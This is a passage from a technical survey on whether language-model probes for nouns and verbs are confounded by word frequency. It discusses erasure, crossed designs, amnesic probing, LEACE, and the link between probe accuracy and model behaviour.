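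Reporting accuracy by frequency band keeps all the data. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) did this for a probe that recovers a subword's spelling from its RoBERTa-Large vector. Each band held 10,000 subwords, ordered from the most common to the rarest, and the probe did better on common ones. But bands with equal numbers of types control frequency poorly. Under Zipf's law, the most common item in the top band is 10,000 times as frequent as the least common, while in the bottom band the ratio is 1.25. A probe could still rely on frequency within the top band.

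Bands of equal width in log frequency avoid this problem. Results for each band also need to include recall for each tag, because the mix of tags varies between bands, which would change overall accuracy. A rare category can contain common words. For example, Li and Subramani reported errors on comparatives and superlatives, which are rare categories but include common words such as "better".

### Erasing frequency

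A researcher can also remove frequency from the vectors before training the probe. Let f be log frequency, and let c be the list of covariances between f and each number in the hidden state h. The edited vector is

h′ = h − c(c·h)/(c·c)

This removes the part of h that points along c. The covariance of h′ with f is then c − c(c·c)/(c·c), which is zero, so no weighted sum of the entries of h′ correlates with log frequency. Removing the direction given by the weights of a regression that predicts f would not generally achieve this, because other directions in h may also correlate with f.

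Erasing frequency from a representation can also remove grammatical information. Suppose a representation contains two numbers. One is a tag marker, 1 for determiners and −1 for nouns, and the other is log frequency, scaled to a variance of 1. The tags are equally common, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. If log frequency follows a bell curve within each tag, a probe can identify the tag with 90.9% accuracy from frequency alone and 100% accuracy from the marker.

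After erasure, only the marker minus 0.8 times log frequency remains, and the best probe on it scores 77.3%. The drop from 100% would look as if the probe had relied on frequency, even though the original representation contained a perfect tag marker. For nouns and verbs, with a correlation of 0.1 between the marker and log frequency, accuracy would stay at practically 100%.

A score above chance after erasure is more informative than a drop in accuracy. If the representation had contained only log frequency, the probe would have scored 50% after erasure. But a linear probe may still use frequency in another form, such as a feature that is high only for the 100 most common words. A researcher can also erase information about whether a word falls in each frequency band, but this removes still more information about tags.

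### Making frequency and tag disagree

A crossed design reverses the relationship between frequency and part of speech from training to test. For example, the training data could contain common verbs and rare nouns, and the test data rare verbs and common nouns. A probe that relies only on frequency would get every test token wrong, while a probe that relies only on a property shared by nouns would be as accurate as it was in training. Nouns and verbs both include plenty of common and rare words, but there are too few rare determiners to use this design with them.

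A high score in the crossed test is strong evidence against reliance on frequency, but a low one is ambiguous because frequency helps the probe fit the training data even when a tag feature is available. Suppose a tag feature and log frequency each separate the training nouns from the training verbs by two standard deviations and vary independently within each class. The best probe weights them equally and scores 92.1% on similar data. In the crossed test, the two features cancel out and its accuracy falls to 50%, although a probe that used only the tag feature would score 84.1% on both datasets.

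To test whether a part-of-speech probe relies on frequency, a researcher can train it on ordinary treebank text and test it separately on common nouns, rare nouns, common verbs and rare verbs. If it does worse on common nouns than on rare ones, and worse on rare verbs than on common ones, that would suggest it uses frequency as a cue for the tag. Poorer vectors for rare words would explain the errors on rare verbs but not those on common nouns.

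## What success on nouns and verbs shows about a model

A noun-verb probe can pass every test for frequency confounds described so far, and the model may still not use the distinction. The table lists three claims that people base on such a probe, the evidence each claim needs, and how frequency could produce the same evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How frequency could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
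| Nouns and verbs are decodable | Held-out accuracy or loss better than the class prior allows | The probe stores the tags of common words or reads word frequency |
| The representation holds a noun-verb category that covers new words and new contexts | Accuracy on words the probe never trained on, and on both uses of words like "love" | The unseen nouns and verbs differ in frequency, or the vector reflects how common the next word is likely to be |
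| The model uses the category to predict text | A change in the model's predictions when an experimenter changes the category and nothing else | The change also removes information about frequency or about particular words |

### Learning the task and encoding the tag

In their case against control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the best probe they can train, and that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about tags as the sentence does. Both claims rest on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add to the information it carries about something else. The theorem applies because BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and a probe computes its output from those vectors.

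The vectors therefore can't contain more information about tags than the sentence does. They contain just as much if tokens in different sentences or positions always have different vectors, because someone could then in principle work out the sentence from them. This is a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences and the space of vectors is continuous.

The argument from mutual information would apply equally to random numbers. Suppose a computer assigned a random list of 1,000 numbers to every token of every possible sentence, so that "love" had one list in "Her love of music grew" and another in "They love the garden". Because the lists would all differ, they would carry as much information about nouns and verbs as BERT's vectors do. But no probe trained on some of these lists could label tokens in new sentences, because the new lists would have nothing in common with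 the old ones. Success on held-out sentences therefore shows that the vectors for training tokens and new tokens share a pattern that a probe can find from limited data, which mutual information doesn't measure.

Defenders of simple probes say that this ease of extraction is what matters. Pimentel and colleagues credit Saphra and Lopez with the argument that a simple probe may reveal whether later parts of a system could easily take advantage of the information. Two invented representations of "love" show the difference:

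- One has a single number, which is 1 for a noun and −1 for a verb.
- The other has two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. "Love" is a noun if they have the same sign and a verb if they don't.

With equal counts of nouns and verbs, both representations carry one bit about the tag, and a small neural network could reach 100% on either, so the best-probe rule gives them the same score. A linear probe reaches 100% on the single number but can only guess on the pair of numbers, where its training loss is lowest when all its weights are zero.

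*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) measures ease of extraction by usable information, the idea behind conditional probing. For linear probes, the single number has one bit of usable information and the pair has none.

That difference also affects how a model can use the information. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so one neuron can use the single number directly. But several neurons together could compute whether two numbers have the same sign, so a model may use information that a linear probe misses.

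The best probe is right for measuring how much information the vectors carry, and a simple probe is right for testing whether the model has arranged nouns and verbs so that they are easy to separate. Neither choice removes the frequency confound, because information can be very easy to extract without being grammatical.

### A category in a few dimensions

The tests on unseen words give good evidence that representations hold something nouns share and verbs lack. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) measured how many dimensions such categories take up. They reduced each vector to d weighted sums of its numbers, trained a small neural network on these sums and looked for the smallest d that kept accuracy within five points of the best. They did this for the 45 Penn tags and for the random labels of a control task.

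| Representation | Real tags: accuracy | Real tags: dimensions | Control labels: accuracy | Control labels: dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, static vectors | 92% | 6 | 95% | 256 |
| ELMo, first layer | 93% | 5 | 88% | 256 |
| BERT, static vectors | 81% | 4 | 77% | 26 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 88% | 6 | 80% | 128 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85% | 10 | 68% | 256 |

If a probe had to store each word's tag separately, it should need about as many dimensions for real tags as for random ones. The actual probe needs far fewer for real tags, which is strong evidence that words with the same tag have something in common. The result shows little about context, though, because tags need just as few dimensions in the static vectors. It also doesn't rule out word frequency, because a frequency signal can fit into one dimension and could occupy one of the five or six.

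Hernandez and Andreas also found smaller subspaces inside the ones that encode all tags. In many layers, about half the dimensions were enough to tell the noun tags from each other and from everything else, and likewise for the verb tags. BERT's static vectors and its layers 1 and 4 had no such compact subspace for nouns.

The categories did not line up with individual neurons. When the probe had to use individual neurons instead of weighted sums, it needed more than half of them. Removing a tag from a representation therefore means removing directions, because switching off a few neurons won't be enough. Hernandez and Andreas used linear transformations to do this in BERT's last layer and selectively impaired its handling of agreement in nouns and verbs, which shows that such subspaces can affect BERT's predictions.

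### Amnesic probing

The best-known intervention on part of speech is amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied to BERT. It removes from the vectors whatever a linear probe can use to predict the tag, then measures how well BERT still predicts words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict tags from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions it uses. The formula is the one for erasing frequency before probing, with the classifier's weights in place of the covariances.
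3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until accuracy is within one point of the majority baseline.
4. Pass the edited vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and compare its accuracy with the original.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions.
6. As a second control, remove the tag directions but supply the correct tag as an extra 32 numbers, then retrain the prediction step.

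Removing random directions shows how much damage comes from removing any part of the vector. If supplying the correct tag restores accuracy after part-of-speech information is removed, that suggests the removal took away little else. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers, with a coarse set of 12 tags and a fine set of 45. They ran the tests with the word visible, so that BERT only had to reproduce it, and with the word masked, so that BERT had to predict it from context.

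| Test | Directions removed | Original accuracy | Tag directions removed | Random directions removed | Tag directions removed, correct tag supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible word, 12 tags | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Masked word, 12 tags | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Visible word, 45 tags | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Masked word, 45 tags | 675 | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 59.5% |

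The masked test with 12 tags is the most relevant to whether BERT uses part of speech to predict text. Removing the tag directions costs 24 points, while removing random ones costs only 2. The effect on nouns and verbs is much smaller than this average:

| Masked word | Original accuracy | Tag directions removed | Random directions removed | Extra loss from tag directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% | 4.7 points |
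| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 44.9% | 9.9 points |
| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% | 83.5% | 66.9 points |
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% | 72.9% | 68.7 points |

Elazar and colleagues removed one distinction at a time and measured BERT's accuracy over all masked words, which was 57.0% before any removal. Accuracy fell to 55.8% without the distinction between nouns and all other words, to 55.6% without the one for verbs, and to 51.0% without the one for determiners. The noun and verb figures are both less than a point below the control, which removed random directions. For nouns, random directions account for nearly half of the loss.

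This result doesn't show that BERT makes no use of the noun and verb categories. There are so few determiners that knowing a masked word is one nearly identifies it, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. A model that lost the noun category could still predict "garden" from the topic of the sentence. A fairer test for nouns would count how often the model still predicts a noun, whether or not it is the correct one.

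Elazar and colleagues made a similar count for other words. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 after it. In their examples, "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final".

### Removing fewer directions

Removing 240 of 768 dimensions is an imprecise intervention. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove only one direction for each tag. Mean projection takes the average vector of the tokens with a tag, subtracts the average vector of all the other tokens and removes the resulting direction. LEACE uses a projection that provably removes all linear information about the tags. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each method removed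 information about the 12 coarse tags.

| Method | Visible word: tags removed | Visible word: random control | Masked word: tags removed | Masked word: random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers, as in the original study | 73.0% | 90.2% | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% | 48.6% | 56.9% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 50.4% | 56.7% |

For masked words, the accuracy loss beyond the random control shrinks from 21 points to 8 with mean projection and 6 with LEACE, so much of the effect in the original study probably came from damage to other information. A real effect remains, and it is larger for the 45 fine tags. When the word is visible, removing those tags with mean projection lowers accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when random directions are removed.

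In this repetition, the original method failed its control on the fine tags. Removing tag directions left BERT with an accuracy of 14.6%, while removing the same number of random directions left it with only 4.9%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference from the original result largely to random factors in training the classifiers, which needed more rounds this time.

The more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE, had little effect on accuracy for nouns and verbs. Mean projection lowered accuracy on nouns by 5.1 points and LEACE raised it by 0.9, while neither changed accuracy on verbs. Both methods lowered accuracy on determiners by 67.7 points. The percentages imply a sample of only about 117 nouns and 52 verbs, from a single run, so an effect of several points on nouns or verbs could easily have gone unnoticed.

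### How frequency returns

Word frequency could also explain the pattern of these losses. Determiners and conjunctions are very common, and "rotate" and "final" are much rarer than "and" and "a". If the tag directions also encode word frequency, removing them could shift BERT's predictions towards rarer words, even if BERT never used the tags.

An invented example shows how the method could go wrong. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, one marking the tag and one representing log frequency. Both have a mean of 1 for determiners and −1 for nouns. Within each tag, they vary independently with a variance of 1, and the two tags are equally common. The model ignores the tag marker and predicts a common word when log frequency is above zero and a rare word when it is below. Its predictions are always right.

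The best linear tag probe gives log frequency and the tag marker equal weight, so the experimenter removes the direction (1, 1). The coordinate the model uses for log frequency now holds half the difference between log frequency and the marker. The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 63%, although it never used the marker.

Neither control would reveal the error. If the vector had hundreds of other numbers, removing one random direction would hardly affect the model. Supplying the correct tag would raise the best possible accuracy to about 87%, because determiners tend to be common. The experimenter would see a large drop in accuracy, almost no drop in the random control, and a good recovery with the correct tag, and would wrongly conclude that the model uses tags.

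The more precise methods remove the same direction in this example, and any method that removes all linear information about the tags has the same problem. If log frequency could still be decoded linearly, and frequency differed on average between the tags, a linear probe could use it to predict the tags, so the removal would be incomplete.

A very frequent word can also skew the average vector for its part of speech. "The" supplies 49% of the determiner tokens in the English Web Treebank, so its vectors get nearly half the weight in the determiner average. Mean projection for determiners would then remove much of what distinguishes "the". Averaging the vectors within each word type first, then across types, would reduce the problem.

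### The formal case against probe-based removal

A probe can also use an unrelated feature even when that feature doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. They assume that the representation keeps the features of a concept, such as a tag, apart from the features the model needs for its main task, and that the concept's features alone separate the classes perfectly. Even under these favourable conditions, the probe gives weight to the main-task features if those features also separate the examples nearest to the boundary.

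Take a tag marker that is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, with a main-task feature that is 0.5 for the nouns and −0.5 for the verbs. A probe that uses only the marker leaves each example at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Giving the main-task feature half as much weight raises the distance to 1.12, so a max-margin probe does so, although both probes are 100% accurate. Removing the probe's direction then replaces the main-task feature b with

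0.8b − 0.4a

where a is the tag marker. For a new noun with b = 0.2, the result is −0.24. The removal has reversed the sign of the feature the model uses and made it depend on the tag.

Kumar and colleagues also tested removal with repeated classifiers on "clean" models, which they had built not to use the concept being removed. One model judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained it only on examples with the same value for the concept, so it couldn't learn to rely on negation. Its accuracy still fell to chance when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model used negation.

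Kumar and colleagues found that stopping the removal early is no safeguard. In a synthetic data set where the two labels matched in 80% of cases, the classifier depended on the concept more at the point when its accuracy dropped than it had before the removal.

None of these tests involved tags or word prediction, and they predate the comparison with LEACE. The conclusion still applies to tags, because tags and frequency are correlated in ordinary text. Kumar and colleagues recommend two checks:

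- **A clean classifier.** Removing a concept should not make a classifier start using it if it didn't before.
- **A spuriousness score.** Compare a classifier with a clean one on the examples where the usual correlation is reversed. The score is |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|, so zero means that the two perform equally well.

No language model is known to ignore parts of speech, but a researcher could train a classifier on a model's hidden states to predict whether a noun is common or rare. Training only on nouns would keep the classifier from relying on the difference between nouns and verbs. The researcher would then remove the noun-verb directions from the hidden states and test the classifier on other nouns. A larger loss of accuracy than in the random control would show that the removal had also removed frequency information.

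The spuriousness score suits the crossed design, which trains a probe on common verbs and rare nouns, then tests it on rare verbs and common nouns. In the earlier example, the probe scored 50% in the crossed test and a probe that used only the tag feature scored 84.1%, so the spuriousness score is |1 − 50/84.1|, or 0.41.

### Number in nouns and verbs

Lasri and colleagues used a more specific test of behaviour. When the verb is masked in "The boy goes to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go", which requires information that "boy" is singular. The researchers trained separate linear probes for grammatical number on nouns and on verbs, removed the directions the probes used, and checked whether BERT still chose the right form.

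Removing the noun directions from the subject impaired BERT's choice, but only in the first eight layers. Removing the masked-verb directions from the masked position impaired it only after the ninth layer. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number information moves from the noun to the verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

The researchers then swapped the directions. Removing verb directions from the noun did no harm, and neither did removing noun directions from the masked verb. This is a better control than random directions, because both sets come from the same kind of probe, trained on the same kind of label. The result makes general damage an unlikely explanation of the original effect.

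BERT therefore handles number differently in nouns and verbs, which suggests that something in its processing distinguishes the two. Spelling may explain part of the separation. The ending "-s" marks the plural in "gardens" but the singular in "grows", which would fit the finding that the noun and verb directions were roughly opposite in the first six layers, though they were mostly unrelated in later layers. The experiment also tested the use of number, and a model could store number separately for nouns and verbs without using the noun-verb distinction to decide which kind of word comes next.

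*Abstraction via exemplars?* comes closer to testing whether a model uses the distinction between nouns and verbs. It found that where in a sentence BERT predicted a new token was affected by whether the token's representation lay among those of known nouns or known verbs. The two regions could still differ in word frequency as well as grammar.

Li and Subramani shifted hidden states in newer models from one inflection to another, but they judged success by the probe's output, which can't show whether the model's predictions changed.

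Ambiguous words would allow an intervention that holds word frequency constant:

1. Take half of the 78 words that Houghton and colleagues found in use as both noun and verb.
2. For each word, subtract the average vector of its verb uses from that of its noun uses.
3. Average these differences over the words. Each word contributes to both sides, so its identity and frequency cancel out.
4. Remove this direction from the vectors of the other 39 words and measure the change in the model's predictions for the next word.
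5. Repeat the procedure with the noun and verb labels shuffled among the occurrences of each word.

For example, a left-to-right model that uses the category should give less probability to an object such as "the garden" after "They love". The direction could still encode how common the next word is likely to be, since nouns and verbs tend to precede different words. Comparing continuations that are about equally common would reduce that risk.

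### Probe accuracy and behaviour

A probe's accuracy on a property doesn't necessarily show how much a model uses that property. Elazar and colleagues found no link between the two across six properties. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with majority baselines of about 59%. Yet removing either property from BERT's last layer slightly improved its prediction of visible words. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from removal was about 0.09, though six data points are too few to establish much.

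Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to where BERT relied on part-of-speech information. For masked words, removing this information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could decode it accurately only towards the last layers. For visible words, probes could decode it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11, a loss of 41 points.

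In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English sentence pairs. A model should give the acceptable sentence in each pair a higher probability than the other.

None of the three probe scores significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. For the best-known type of probe, a model with a score 10 points higher did 1.3 points better on BLiMP, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). For another type, the slope was zero. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on one of BLiMP's 13 groups of grammatical patterns, the agreement of words such as "himself" with the words they refer to. But scores on a control probe for similarity in word meaning correlated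 strongly with accuracy on a different group, irregular word forms, so a link between one probe and one group may have little to do with syntax.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the grammatical connection that a sentence pair depends on, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40 to 60% of cases.

This is good evidence against ranking models by syntactic probe scores, but weaker evidence about whether any one model uses what a probe finds. Overall BLiMP accuracy varied by less than about ten points between the models, which makes a relationship with probe scores hard to detect. Every model could also depend on a property that all of them represent well. The probes tested sentence structure rather than part-of-speech tags. A similar comparison for nouns and verbs would need a harder measure than treebank accuracy,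 such as accuracy on ambiguous words in their less common role, because common words with a fixed tag would otherwise hide most of the differences between models.
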